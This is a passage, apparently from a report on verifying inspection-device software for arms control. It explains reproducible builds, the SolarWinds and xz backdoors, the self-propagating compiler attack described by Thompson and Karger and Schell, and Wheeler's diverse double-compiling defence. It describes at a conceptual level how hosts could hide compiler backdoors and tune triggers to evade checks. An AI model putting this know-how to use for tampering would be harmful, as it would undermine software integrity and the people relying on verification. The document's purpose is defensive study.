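Debian is the largest test of whether people can routinely rebuild executables from source. It compiles tens of thousands of packages and distributes the executables, and most users never see the source. Since 9 May 2026, Debian has barred packages from "testing", the collection from which it makes its next release, if independent rebuilding cannot reproduce them. *Bits from the release team* applies this rule to new packages and to any package already in testing that stops being reproducible. Debian's policy had said since 2017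 only that packages "should" be reproducible.

Gevers, who announced the rule, added that there will be exceptions. A developer who cannot fix a package has to file a request explaining why, and the team hopes the number of exceptions will fall.

The check uses rebuilderd, a program that watches a distribution's official packages and tries to reproduce each one. When Debian first builds a package, it records the versions of all the tools in a file. The rebuilder reads this file, installs the same versions, compiles the source, and compares the result with the package that users download. Debian's *Reproducible builds* lists what may still differ between the two machines, including the clock, the processor model, the number of cores, the kernel version and the order of files on the disk. A treaty could include a similar list, so that the two sides agree beforehand on what counts as the same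 environment.

It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* gives a reproducibility rate of 98.29 percent for Debian's coming release, with 23,731 packages reproduced and 414 not. This figure covers only packages that are the same for every type of processor, which mostly contain scripts, documentation and data. The figures Levsen presented in July 2025 for compiled packages are more relevant to inspectors. They ranged from 89.6 percent for IBM's POWER processors to 97.1 percent for older Intel-type ones.

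Debian's developers also run the stress test, in which they build each package twice under varied conditions. Reproducible Builds reports that 95.4 percent of the coming release's packages pass it on ordinary 64-bit PCs and 3.3 percent do not. Gevers acknowledges that some people call the rebuild the "easy" test, but argues that it is the one that matters to users because it checks the files they actually install. According to the May report of Reproducible Builds, two matching test builds show that a package could be reproduced, but only a rebuild of the distributed file can reveal tampering with the official build machine. For the same reason, an inspector gains little from a host's assurance that its program compiles identically twice in the host's own laboratory.

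A single rebuilder is also a single point of failure. Levsen asked other people to run their own rebuilders, since nobody should have to trust him alone. He counted about five for the Arch Linux distribution, one for Fedora and three for Debian.

Software whose developers have not worked on this is much less likely to rebuild identically. The July report of Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 12,180 releases from the main public collection of Python packages. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of their rebuilds. The researchers wrote a program to strip out differences they considered irrelevant. With those removed, 60.2 and 78.9 percent of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent. This is useful to a company that wants to catch common malware. Two states would have to review each rule for ignoring a difference, and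 in a 300-line program it is easier to remove the difference.

Levsen calls full reproducibility a political decision and "nothing technical". That is probably too strong for a whole operating system but about right for an inspection device, because the host writes the program from scratch and the inspector can refuse the device until the builds match.

A build can stop being reproducible over time. In another study in the July report, researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a collection of free Android apps. All had been published from 2018 onwards, and F-Droid had once confirmed them as reproducible. Only 83 percent would still build, and missing components caused 76 percent of the failures. Of those that did build, 94 percent were still identical, so the check had stopped working for more than a fifth of the total. An arms control treaty may last longer than the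 period studied, so each side should store its own copy of the whole toolchain, with a computer that can run it.

### Firmware, vendor files and signatures

OpenWrt, a Linux system for home routers, is one of the closest public comparisons to an inspection device because its developers produce complete firmware images, each a single file with everything that goes into the router's memory. Reproducible Builds' *OpenWrt* (2024) compares two builds for one family of routers. All 1,748 packages were identical in both builds, but only 930 of 969 images (96 percent) were. Since the packages all matched, the 39 mismatches probably arose in the kernel or in the packing of the final file.

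These tests were fairly undemanding. Reproducible Builds' *OpenWrt* reports that both builds used the same toolchain, and that the comparison tool cannot interpret many of the raw image files, which makes differences hard to diagnose. Since July 2026, Reproducible Builds has also published results from independent rebuilds of OpenWrt's official images, which are a stronger check.

Firmware often includes machine code that the developer did not write. A chip maker may supply a compiled file that starts the memory or runs a radio, but not its source code. The build copies this file into the image, so that part of the rebuilt image will match no matter what the file does. If a vendor file takes up 6,000 bytes of an 8,192-byte image, a perfect match links only the remaining 2,192 bytes to source code that reviewers can read.

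The PNNL guidelines require source code for every library routine in the device. If a routine comes with a compiler but without source, Geelhood and colleagues would consider accepting a version that the host has translated back from machine code and annotated. Their one exception is for code that a manufacturer has built permanently into a standard processor. They accept this code without source if the device's designer could not change it without destroying the chip, and if the chip sells widely enough for the inspector to buy one independently and compare.

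A vendor file in rewritable memory doesn't qualify, because the host can change it. The inspector could get the same file through an unrelated customer of the chip maker and compare the two copies. A match would show that the host had not altered the file, though the chip maker could have put a backdoor in every copy. The two-lamp device has no radio or screen, so its designers can look for a processor that needs no vendor file.

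Many chips refuse to run firmware without a valid digital signature, a number that the manufacturer computes from the file with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Inspectors don't have the secret key, so they can't reproduce the signature. They usually remove it from the host's file, compare the rest with their own build, and check the signature separately with the public key. Alternatively, the host supplies the signature as an extra input file and the build script attaches it. Debian uses this second method for its signed boot loaders.

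A signed executable contains some bytes that the inspector cannot reproduce, and the host has some control over them. Common signature methods use a fresh random number each time, so one file has a vast number of valid signatures. The host could keep signing until the signature ended in a chosen 16-bit pattern, which would take about 65,000 attempts, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. The pattern does no harm unless the program reads it, so reviewers should check that only the signature-checking code reads those bytes.

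Signing could also be made repeatable, but the May report cites a warning by David A. Wheeler, a software security specialist, that naive ways of doing this can reveal the secret key. With some methods, anyone can calculate the key from two different files signed with the same "random" number. Leaving out the signature is simpler for the two-lamp device, since the inspector compares the whole program anyway.

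### SolarWinds and xz

Attackers have distributed executables containing backdoors that were not in the source code to thousands of organisations. In 2020, fewer than 18,000 customers of the American company SolarWinds installed updates to its network management software, Orion, that contained such a backdoor. The intruders, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence, used it to enter a much smaller number of networks, including those of several US government departments.

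In January 2021, the security firm CrowdStrike published an analysis of how the backdoor got in. The intruders had placed a small program on SolarWinds' build machine that checked every second whether the compiler had started on Orion. When it had, the program checked that one source file was the version it expected, since a mismatch could have made the build fail and attracted attention. It then replaced the file with a version that contained the backdoor and put the original back after the compiler finished. SolarWinds signed the result as usual, so customers received a backdoored file with a valid signature.

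Reading the stored source code afterwards would not have revealed the backdoor. Rebuilding from that source on a separate clean machine would have produced an executable without it, and comparing that executable with the released one would have exposed the difference, provided that Orion's build was otherwise reproducible. If it wasn't, the backdoor would have been one difference among many. An inspector should fear a very similar attack by the host, and a rebuild is well suited to catching it.

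The rebuild would have helped less with xz, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in two recent versions of xz, which would have let the holder of a particular secret key run commands on affected machines. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning the project's trust and had become one of its maintainers.

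Jia Tan disguised the backdoor's machine code as compressed test files in the public source repository. The line that started its extraction during a build was only in the release archive, the bundle of files from which distributions compile their packages. Anyone who rebuilt from that archive with the same instructions would have reproduced the backdoor bit for bit and recorded a match.

Two further comparisons could have helped. A build from the public repository would have lacked the crucial line and produced a clean library. Freund found that the malicious script acted only under particular conditions, among them that the build was for a 64-bit Intel-type processor and was producing a Debian or Red Hat-style package. A build outside the packaging system would therefore also have been clean, and somebody might have asked why it differed from the packaged one.

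Release archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons, because developers add generated files to them. One study in the July report examined 2,984 Python packages and found that the usual way of matching a release to its repository, by version label, failed for 15 percent of them. That left auditors with more than 10 million recorded changes to search. The study's method, which matches file contents, cut this to under 65,000.

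An inspector can avoid most of this by restricting what counts as source. The host should deliver only files that people wrote, and the build script should generate everything else in front of the inspector. The package should contain no compressed files or unexplained data, including test data. Under these rules, the xz attacker would have had to put the machine code in readable source.

### What a match establishes

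Researchers have proposed ways to link an executable to its source without repeating the build. In one, described in the February report of Reproducible Builds (2026), Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus run the compiler inside a system that also produces a cryptographic proof that the claimed compiler processed the claimed source. This method might suit a host that refuses to hand over its toolchain. Kettle, described in the May report, runs the build inside a protected area of a processor, and the processor signs a record of the source, tools and output. The inspector must then trust the processor's manufacturer, which is hard to accept if the manufacturer is in the host's country.

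A rebuild needs no new cryptography or trusted chip, and two states could do it with the ordinary computers they already have. An exact match supports only the claim that this source code, compiled with this toolchain according to these instructions, produces this executable. Levsen notes that insecure software remains insecure when it builds reproducibly, so if the two-lamp program has a flaw like Åkesson's, the rebuilt executable will have it too. A match also does not rule out a corrupted compiler.

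## How a compiler can hide a backdoor that no source code shows

Suppose an unaltered compiler would turn the two-lamp program into 6,000 bytes of machine code. The host alters its own copy of the compiler so that, whenever it compiles this program, it adds 40 bytes that turn the lamp green if somebody holds the start button a second too long. The host installs the resulting 6,040 bytes in the device and hands over the source code and the altered compiler. The inspector's team follows the rebuild procedure on a clean machine and gets exactly the same 6,040 bytes, because the same compiler made the same addition both times.

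The team could ask for the compiler's source code, read it, and build a fresh compiler from it. If the host altered only the compiler's executable, and the alteration doesn't copy itself, the fresh compiler will lack the alteration and the team will see a difference. A trusting-trust attack also survives this step, because the altered compiler inserts a backdoor into chosen programs and the same alteration into new copies of itself.

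### A warning about Multics

Two US Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, gave the first public description of this kind of backdoor in *Multics Security Evaluation: Vulnerability Analysis* (1974). They had tested the security of Multics, an operating system that let many people share one large computer, and had planted backdoors, which they called trap doors, directly in its machine code. A customer could remove such a backdoor by recompiling the system from source. But most of the core of Multics was written in PL/I, and so was the PL/I compiler. An intruder could alter the compiler to detect when it was compiling part of the core, add a backdoor there, and leave the addition out of the printed listing. Because the compiler also compiled itself, the alteration could survive recompiling the compiler.

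Karger and Schell estimated that the attack would cost perhaps five times as much as their others, which comes to less than $20,000. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times their figures a nominal expense.

Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, recall that the contract for an Air Force computer centre in the Pentagon required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code so that the customer could recompile it. To test how far a planted backdoor would travel, they put a harmless one in the operating system, not the compiler, on the development machine at MIT, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Their original report hinted at it, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at a General Motors site.

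The US government's highest security rating later required manufacturers to build new versions from source with a compiler that they kept under strict control. This rule protects well against outside intruders, but not against whoever controls the compiler, which in an inspection is the host.

### Thompson's three stages

Most programmers know the attack from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix. He built up to it in three stages in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his Turing Award lecture, given in 1983 and published in 1984. He credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" until Karger and Schell sent him a new copy of their report.

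He began with a program that prints its own source code. This well-known programming exercise shows that a program can contain a complete description of itself and so can reproduce itself.

He then showed that a compiler's executable can contain information that its source code lacks. In C, programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. Suppose a C compiler does not yet support `\v`. A programmer adds a line to its source stating that `\v` means character 11, and compiles it. The new executable supports `\v`, so the programmer can rewrite the line to state that `\v` means `\v`. This circular-looking line works because the executable that compiles it already contains the number. From then on, every new executable contains the 11 even though it no longer appears in the source code.

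In the last stage Thompson did the same with a backdoor, adding two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One made the compiler insert a way in for him whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and the other made it insert both pieces whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this source once and then deleted both pieces from it.

| Build | Compiler source | Executable that compiles it | Result |
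|---|---|---|---|
| First | Contains both alterations | Honest | Altered compiler |
| Second | Clean | The altered compiler from the first build | Altered compiler |
| Every later one | Clean | The altered compiler from the build before | Altered compiler |

The alteration survives because an earlier version of the compiler builds each new one. If the compiler were written in another language, a different compiler would build it and the alteration would disappear, unless the attacker had altered that compiler too. Many C compilers, including GCC, a widely used free compiler, build themselves. White concludes that without a way to test a suspect compiler directly, an inspector would also have to authenticate all its previous versions.

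The chain can also cross from one machine to another. The processor in the two-lamp device is probably too small to run a compiler, so programmers would compile its software on an ordinary PC. The PC's own compiler produced the compiler they use for this, so the alteration could also start there.

### Trigger, payload and non-discovery

Wheeler writes in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) that the attack depends on triggers, payloads and non-discovery. A trigger is a condition the attacker sets, under which a malicious event is to occur. A payload is the code that carries out the event. Non-discovery means that the victims do not detect the attack before, during or after it.

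A useful attack needs at least two triggers that can occur during compilation. In the two-lamp case, one occurs when the compiler reads the lamp program, and its payload adds the 40 bytes. The other occurs when the compiler reads its own source code, and its payload adds the whole alteration to the new compiler. Holding the start button is a separate trigger that works only in the finished device.

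Non-discovery is easier for a compiler than for most malicious software. Every compiler reads source code and writes machine code, so an altered one does nothing that monitoring software would find unusual. The checks described so far do no better:

| The inspector's check | Result | Why the switch escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lamp program's source | Nothing wrong | The 40 bytes exist only in machine code |
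| Rebuild the lamp program with the host's compiler | Exact match | The compiler adds the same 40 bytes again |
| Read the compiler's source | Nothing wrong | The host deleted the alteration after compiling it once |
| Rebuild the compiler with itself | Exact match | The compiler copies its alteration into the new version |
| Measure known radioactive sources | Correct lamps | Nobody holds the button too long |

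Compiler developers routinely run a version of the fourth check. They build the compiler three times, using each result for the next build, and compare the last two executables. The test is popular because it finds many accidental errors, but Wheeler points out that a maliciously altered compiler can pass it.

The inspector could still read the machine code. Wheeler considers this impractical for a modern compiler, which is far too large and changes too often. It is realistic for the lamp program, but the inspector needs a disassembler, a tool that turns machine code back into readable instructions, and that tool could also be compromised. In his own trial, Thompson altered the disassembler to hide the attack.

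### PNNL's compiler rules

The exact rebuild in the PNNL guidelines of 2001 requires the host to hand over its own compiler and assembler. The inspector's staff run the build on the inspector's own computer, but they still rely on the host for the tools that could insert a backdoor.

The guidelines contain partial answers. Geelhood and colleagues allow only one compiler per programming language, because authentication work would grow as some power of the number of compilers. They prefer an open-source compiler but would accept a commercial one that the inspector can buy independently at home, if both sides agree on a valid way to verify that nobody has corrupted it. Their example is an anonymous purchase, followed by a digital signature check or a byte-for-byte comparison of the copies.

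Open source code is little help if the inspector only reads it, as Thompson showed. The inspector can also get the same compiler version from an unrelated supplier and compare what the two copies produce. The compiler executables themselves may differ for harmless reasons if different people built them. But with the same version and settings, an unaltered copy will turn the lamp program into 6,000 bytes, and the host's copy will turn it into 6,040. This comparison would catch a host that altered only the copy it handed over.

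The anonymous purchase serves the same purpose for commercial software. A seller that doesn't know who is buying can't give the inspector a special copy, so if the host's copy matches the inspector's, the host is using the same software as every other customer. Every copy could still contain a backdoor, such as when the compiler's maker is in the host's country and the state persuades or orders it to add one. Checking the maker's signature is a weaker test than comparing copies, because it confirms only that someone with the maker's key signed the file. SolarWinds, for example, signed an update that contained a backdoor.

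The assembly listing requested in the guidelines has a similar weakness, because an altered compiler would also write the listing and could leave out the instructions it added, as the compiler imagined by Karger and Schell did. To find such omissions, the team would have to disassemble the 6,040 bytes with a tool from its own supplier and compare the result with the listing, which is perhaps a few days' work for a program this small. If the host's compiler lists the extra instructions but presents them as part of the χ² calculation, a reader has to notice that the calculation doesn't need them.

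The 2001 rules protect decently against a host that tampers with its own copy, if the inspector actually carries out the comparison. They don't protect against an alteration that both the host's and the inspector's copies inherited from a common ancestor. Protecting against that takes a compiler with a different ancestry, as in diverse double-compiling, or a toolchain built up from a program small enough to read.

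### Is the attack too fragile?

Several readers who commented on Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* in 2006 thought the attack's reputation was exaggerated. One argued that an altered compiler could only be expected to recognise compilers very similar to itself. Another pointed out that it cannot handle programming languages that nobody has invented yet. Programs change often, so a trigger that recognises the current login program may miss a later version.

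Wheeler calls this weakness fragility. A trigger can occur when the attacker doesn't want it to, which risks exposure, or fail to occur when it should. If every trigger that copies the alteration fails, the next rebuild produces a clean compiler and the attack ends. Wheeler answers that an attacker can include many narrow triggers so that some survive. He also argues that any misbehaviour will look like an ordinary compiler defect, which programmers tend to work around without investigating. Schneier adds that compilers have grown more complex, which gives attackers more places to hide an attack.

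The objection is fairly strong for ordinary software, where a backdoor must survive decades of changes, but much weaker for an inspection device. The two states agree on the source code and then freeze it, and Geelhood and colleagues ask for that agreement early. The host wrote the lamp program and supplies the compiler, so it knows the exact text of both programs that its triggers must recognise, and neither text will change before the inspector compiles it.

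The inspector can restore some of the fragility. White's summary of an earlier paper by Wheeler lists changes to source code that leave the machine code the same, such as different spacing or variable names. Wheeler meant them to strengthen diverse double-compiling, but they also provide an easy test of the host's compiler. The team makes a few hundred such changes to the lamp program at home and compiles each version. A trigger that depends on the exact text will miss these versions, and the output will shrink to 6,000 bytes. To prevent this, the host would need a trigger that recognises the calculation however it is written, which is harder to build and more likely to go off by accident.

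A host could also try to corrupt a public compiler, so that the inspector's independent copy contains the alteration too. The inspector can make this harder by insisting on a release older than the lamp program, because a fragile trigger is difficult to design for a program that doesn't exist yet. But the host also writes the lamp program, so it could plant a trigger for some unusual but innocent-looking arrangement of code, wait a few years, and then write the program to contain it. Geelhood and colleagues may have had something similar in mind with their rule against code that depends on one compiler. Rewriting parts of the program before a test compilation would make the host's plan much less reliable.

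### Thompson's trial, Induc and XcodeGhost

Thompson got another group at Bell Labs, where he worked, to use his altered compiler. White and Wheeler both write that nobody ever detected the attack, and Wheeler adds that, according to Thompson, the compiler never left Bell Labs. But according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, somebody in the other group noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a mistake in Thompson's code. The group rebuilt the compiler from assembly language, which by accident stopped the backdoor from passing to new versions of the compiler.

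The accounts may not conflict, since the department could have fixed what it took for a bug without realising it was an attack. The notes are second-hand, so the story deserves some caution. If it is right, the developers' usual self-test would have caught Thompson's version, because no two successive builds would have been identical. The code still exists, and a programmer runs the backdoored compiler from it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*.

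The Induc virus, which antivirus companies identified in August 2009, spread through Delphi, a tool for writing Windows programs. When an infected program ran on a computer with one of several older versions of Delphi, the virus replaced a standard library file that Delphi builds into every program. Everything the developer compiled afterwards carried the virus, though the developer's own source code was clean. The virus did not change the compiler's main executable, although Wheeler describes it as modifying the compiler itself. The antivirus company Sophos said within days that it had received more than 3,000 different infected programs. The original version did nothing except spread.

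Like Thompson's backdoor, Induc copied itself, but it passed from a developer's tools into programs, and from those programs into other developers' tools. Analysts found it by examining infected programs, months after it had started to spread.

XcodeGhost became public in September 2015. Xcode is Apple's free toolkit for writing iPhone apps. Downloads from Apple were slow in China, so many developers there got copies from file-sharing services. Somebody had altered some of those copies to link an extra component into every app built with them. The component collected details about the phone and the app and sent them to a server the attacker controlled. Affected apps included a version of WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. Emails released in a 2021 lawsuit show that Apple counted about 2,500 affected apps and 128 million users who had downloaded them.

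XcodeGhost did not copy itself, because an infected app could not alter anyone's copy of Xcode. Tencent, which makes WeChat, reported that its security staff had noticed an app sending encrypted data to an unfamiliar address when it started and closed.

PNNL's byte-for-byte comparison would have caught Induc and XcodeGhost at once, since a clean copy of Delphi or Xcode was easy to get. Both were also detectable because they spread widely or contacted a server. A switch in the two-lamp device would do neither, since it would be in only a handful of devices with no network connection and would act only when the host chose. No complete trusting-trust attack outside Bell Labs has become public, but that is fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried one, since such an attack depends on going undetected.

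### Assemblers, linkers and microcode

In a passage that Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes, Thompson said that instead of the C compiler he could have picked any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, a loader or even hardware microcode. He added that the lower the program's level, the harder the alteration would be to detect.

Karger and Schell noted in 1974 that an attacker could put the same kind of trap door in an assembler as in a compiler. GCC writes its output as assembly language and then starts a separate assembler to turn this into machine code, so an inspector who has fully checked the compiler still has to check the assembler. XcodeGhost and Induc are real examples of attacks on the linker and its libraries. Both added their code to the finished program without changing the compiler itself. If a device has an operating system or start-up code,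 White also requires the inspector to authenticate the compilers and assemblers that built them, which are often not the ones that built the measuring program.

The operating system on the build computer can also alter the compiler. One of Schneier's readers described a system that patches a clean compiler in memory each time it runs, so the compiler's file on the disk never changes. This is another reason for the inspector to compile on a machine the host has never touched. A machine's start-up code can also insert a trap door each time the system comes up. Karger and Schell, who described this method, thought it relatively safe from both detection and recompilation because few people understand that code well.

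Microcode is the layer of instructions inside a processor that carries out its more complicated operations. It falls under the exception that Geelhood and colleagues make for code fixed in a widely sold chip. That exception was reasonable for the processors they had in mind, but many PC processors now load microcode updates when they start. In 2025, Google security researchers showed that they could load their own microcode into several generations of AMD processors, because AMD had used an unsuitable method to check the updates. In their demonstration, they made the instruction that should return a random number always return 4. The attack required full control of the computer, and AMD has since issued a fix. The designers of the two-lamp device can choose a processor whose microcode nobody can update.

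Thompson was right that low-level alterations are harder to detect, but they are also harder to target at a particular program. A compiler receives the whole lamp program as text, including the names its programmers chose, whereas microcode would have to detect from individual instructions that a compiler was running and that it was compiling the lamp program. The fragility objection is therefore strongest for microcode, even if the source code is frozen. An inspector with limited time should probably check the compiler, assembler and linker first.

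When Wheeler announced his dissertation on a mailing list, Evron (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, replied that the problem goes up and down the chain of trust forever, until people take something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that an inspector can widen "compiler" to include the assembler, the linker or the entire operating system, and then check all of it against an independent set of tools. This requires the source code for everything included and a second toolchain that can compile it. He agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but did not think the faith was blind once they had tested one set of tools against another.

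## Diverse double-compiling

In diverse double-compiling (DDC), the inspector rebuilds a compiler by way of a second, independent compiler and compares the result with the original. In *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler credits the idea to Henry Spencer, who described it in a few sentences and later forgot about it. Wheeler named the method, published a first paper on it in 2005 and completed his dissertation on it in 2009.

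Earlier proposals also used a second compiler, but to replace the suspect one. Wheeler points out that this only changes which compiler people have to trust completely, and that they might even replace a clean compiler with a corrupted one. DDC keeps the original compiler in use and uses the second one to check it.

### Two compilations and a comparison

Suppose the host has handed over the compiler that built the two-lamp program. The inspector's team works with four things, for which Wheeler uses short names:

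- cA is the host's compiler executable, which may be corrupted.
- sA is the source code that the host supplies for cA.
- sP is the source code of the parent, the compiler with which the host says it built cA.
- cT is the executable of a trusted compiler that the team chooses itself.

If compile(s, c) stands for the executable that compiler c produces from source s, the team carries out two steps:

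stage1 = compile(sP, cT)

stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)

The team then compares stage2 with cA bit for bit. If they are identical and some assumptions hold, cA does what sA specifies and nothing else.

Many compilers are their own parents. The developers compile a new version, then use the result to compile the same source again, so that the compiler they release benefits from its own improvements. In that case sP and sA are the same, and the team needs only one set of source code. The parent of the two-lamp device's compiler is probably an ordinary PC compiler, so the team needs the source of both.

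Before starting DDC, the team should repeat the host's claimed build with the host's own parent compiler and see whether it produces cA. A corrupted compiler can pass this check. But if an uncorrupted one fails it, the team is missing some detail of the build, and DDC would fail for the same reason. Wheeler compares the check to the control in an experiment.

### Why the two compilers can produce different code

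DDC does not require two different compilers to produce the same machine code, which they almost never do. Many people think it has this requirement, and Wheeler complains that he rejected the idea in both the paper and the dissertation, but "somehow it does not sink in".

Two C compilers will turn a program that prints the result of 2 + 2 into different machine code, but both versions will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is another program. Different compilers built the host's parent compiler and stage1 from sP, so their bytes differ, but they carry out the same steps. When each of them compiles sA, they should write identical files, and the team compares only those files.

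This works as long as the compiler's source code relies only on things that both compilers treat alike. A C program that reads a number and adds one will turn 5 into 6 whichever compiler translated it. For an input of 2,147,483,648, the results may differ, because the C standard does not require an ordinary integer to hold a number that large. A compiler's source code can also contain operations whose results depend on which compiler translated it.

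The trusted compiler can generate code for another kind of processor, which Wheeler considers an improvement. The team could run stage1 on a computer with an unrelated processor to produce the PC version of the host's compiler. An alteration that works only on PCs could not act there.

The bit-for-bit comparison is also what makes DDC practical. No program can decide in every case whether two different executables do the same thing.

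### Four cases

Suppose the host's compiler is its own parent, and its unaltered executable is 500,000 bytes. A trusting-trust alteration adds 1,000 bytes. The inspector's compiler is simple and produces inefficient code, so it compiles the same source into a 640,000-byte executable.

| Case | Host's compiler (cA) | stage1 | stage2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 500,000 bytes | 640,000 bytes, honest | 500,000 bytes | Match, correctly |
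| Only the host's compiler corrupted | 501,000 bytes | 640,000 bytes, honest | 500,000 bytes | Mismatch, correctly |
| Both corrupted, in different ways | 501,000 bytes | 643,000 bytes, with the trusted compiler's alteration | 502,000 bytes | Mismatch, correctly |
| Both corrupted in the same way | 501,000 bytes | 641,500 bytes, with the same alteration as the host's | 501,000 bytes | Match, wrongly |

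The test gives a wrong match only if both compilers carry alterations that have the same effect on this source code. The trusted compiler would have to recognise the source of the host's compiler, and its alteration would have to lead to exactly the same 1,000 extra bytes two steps later.

A corrupted trusted compiler can also cause a mismatch when the host's compiler is clean, though an alteration that targets some other program doesn't affect the test. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't show which compiler is at fault. The team can repeat the test with two more trusted compilers from unrelated suppliers. If all three give the same stage2, the host's compiler is almost certainly the one that doesn't match its source.

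### The proof and its assumptions

Wheeler wrote a formal proof that a match means what he claims. It uses a strict notion of correspondence, under which an executable corresponds exactly to its source if it does nothing more, nothing less and nothing different from what the source specifies. Leaving out the notation, the proof runs as follows:

1. The trusted compiler translates sP accurately, so stage1 does what sP specifies.
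2. sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately, so stage1 translates sA accurately.
3. The team made stage2 by compiling sA with stage1, so stage2 corresponds exactly to sA.
4. If cA is identical to stage2, cA also corresponds exactly to sA.

A second proof, in the opposite direction, shows that stage2 and cA always match if the host's compiler has the origin the host claims and a few technical conditions hold. Without this result, honest compilers might routinely fail the test, and a mismatch would be worthless as evidence. An automatic prover found both proofs, and a separate program verified each step. Wheeler published the prover's output unedited to avoid any suspicion of copying errors.

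The logic is simple enough that any weakness must be in the assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The trusted compiler translates sP accurately | Usually a mismatch, but a wrong match if cA contains the same error or alteration | Somebody corrupted both compilers in the same way |
| sP describes a compiler that translates sA accurately | A wrong match is possible | The host writes the alteration openly into the parent's source and leaves it out of sA |
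| The team really ran both steps and compared the right files | A wrong match is possible | Malicious software on the test computer replaces stage2 with a copy of cA |
| The compiler that sP describes always writes the same output for sA, wherever it runs | An honest compiler fails | The compiler copies leftover contents of memory into its output |
| The host's parent compiler corresponds to sP | A mismatch | The parent was corrupted, or a bug in an earlier compiler distorted it |
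| The host built cA from sA with that parent | A mismatch | The host swapped in another executable, or left out a build option |

The first three assumptions matter most to an inspector, because if one of them is false, a corrupted compiler can pass the test. The team can protect the third by working on an isolated computer. It should also read cA directly from the disk while the host's operating system is not running, since a corrupted operating system could supply a clean copy when the file is read but run a different one.

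The second assumption is easier to overlook. The team has to review sP as closely as sA, because the host could otherwise hide the alteration in sP, and both stage1 and cA would pick it up. If sP and sA are versions of the same compiler, the team can read one in full and then only the differences.

The last three assumptions make a mismatch ambiguous. It proves that at least one assumption is false, but not which one, and some of the possible causes are innocent. For example, an honest compiler would fail the check if the host had added a few unused bytes to the end of it. As with ordinary rebuilds, the inspector should ask the host to explain a mismatch.

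### What makes a compiler "trusted"

The trusted compiler can be slow, produce slow code, contain many bugs and support only the part of the language that the parent's source uses. It can even be malicious. The test only requires good reason to believe that the compiler contains no trigger or payload that affects this particular source code. Wheeler calls a compiler "trusted" if somebody relies on it and "trustworthy" if there is evidence that it deserves that reliance.

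The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how different the two compilers are. They should share no source code or ancestors. Ideally, no version of the host's compiler ever built any version of the trusted one, because it could have inserted a backdoor. A compiler older than the host's is a good choice, provided the team can show that its copy is that old. Unrelated hardware also helps, even if the team only simulates it.

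One objection to DDC comes from research on fault tolerance. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different people write programs to the same specification and ran them on a million test inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, so separately written programs may not be as independent as they seem. Wheeler accepts the result but thinks it has little bearing on DDC. Two compilers might share an ordinary bug, and DDC could miss it. But an alteration that recognises its own source code and copies itself has to be designed deliberately, and no two teams will write the same one by accident. I think a shared bug usually matters less to an inspector than a shared alteration, although a host can exploit bugs too.

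### Wheeler's demonstrations

Wheeler first tried DDC on the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), a small free compiler by Fabrice Bellard. He compiled three successive versions, each with the one before, treated the last as the suspect, and used GCC as the trusted compiler. Although nobody had corrupted tcc, the files did not match, and he traced the difference to two harmless bugs.

One bug concerned small negative constants. PC processors can store these in one byte instead of four, and tcc is supposed to use the short form whenever it can. When tcc compiled itself, it mistranslated the line that checks whether the short form will work, so the tcc-built tcc wrote certain instructions in six bytes where the GCC-built one used three. The other bug was that tcc stored the number zero in 12 bytes but set only 10 of them, leaving the last two with whatever was already in memory. Once Wheeler had worked around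 both bugs in the source, the compiler and its library matched bit for bit. He later found that the first bug was already on tcc's to-do list.

This trial showed that an uncorrupted compiler can pass DDC and that DDC can expose tiny errors, but it did not include an attack. To test one, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers that the computer scientist Wolfgang Goerigk had written for research, one correct and one deliberately corrupted. Both compiled a factorial program into identical code. Both also reproduced themselves from the correct source, so they passed the self-test that compiler developers rely on. But the corrupted one secretly replaced a particular login program with another.

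With an existing Lisp system as the trusted compiler, stage2 matched the correct compiler and differed from the corrupted one. Printed as text, the correct executable is about 60 lines long and the corrupted one about 330, and the extra lines include the text of the login program. Wheeler saw at once that something was wrong, since a compiler has no reason to look for a login program. A state would hide its alteration much better, but it could not avoid the mismatch, which can be detected without understanding the extra code.

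The largest demonstration used GCC. Wheeler tried many times to test the copy that came with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but gave up because Fedora had not recorded enough about how it built the compiler. Instead, he built his own executable of GCC 3.0.4 starting from Fedora's GCC, then repeated the process starting from Intel's commercial compiler. Intel's compiler was a reasonable choice because a different organisation makes it and Intel would have risked a copyright lawsuit by copying much of GCC's code into it. Wheeler used an old version of GCC because Intel's compiler could not easily compile three newer ones.

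The files still differed at first. GCC stored the name of the build directory in its executable, so both builds had to use the same directory. GCC's manual also said that the final round of the build compiled everything afresh, but the build instructions reused one library from the round before, so the finished compiler mixed code from two different compilers. Wheeler took a long time to find this. After he forced the library to rebuild, all seven files matched, nearly 7.9 million bytes in total.

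He left the assembler, the linker and the operating system out of the GCC test, so an alteration in one of those could have gone undetected. He also tested an executable that he had built for the purpose, so the result is not evidence about any copy of GCC that other people were using. The test shows that DDC works on a large industrial compiler if somebody has the patience and knows every detail of the build. A host that wants its compiler to pass should record those details while building it.

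### Later uses

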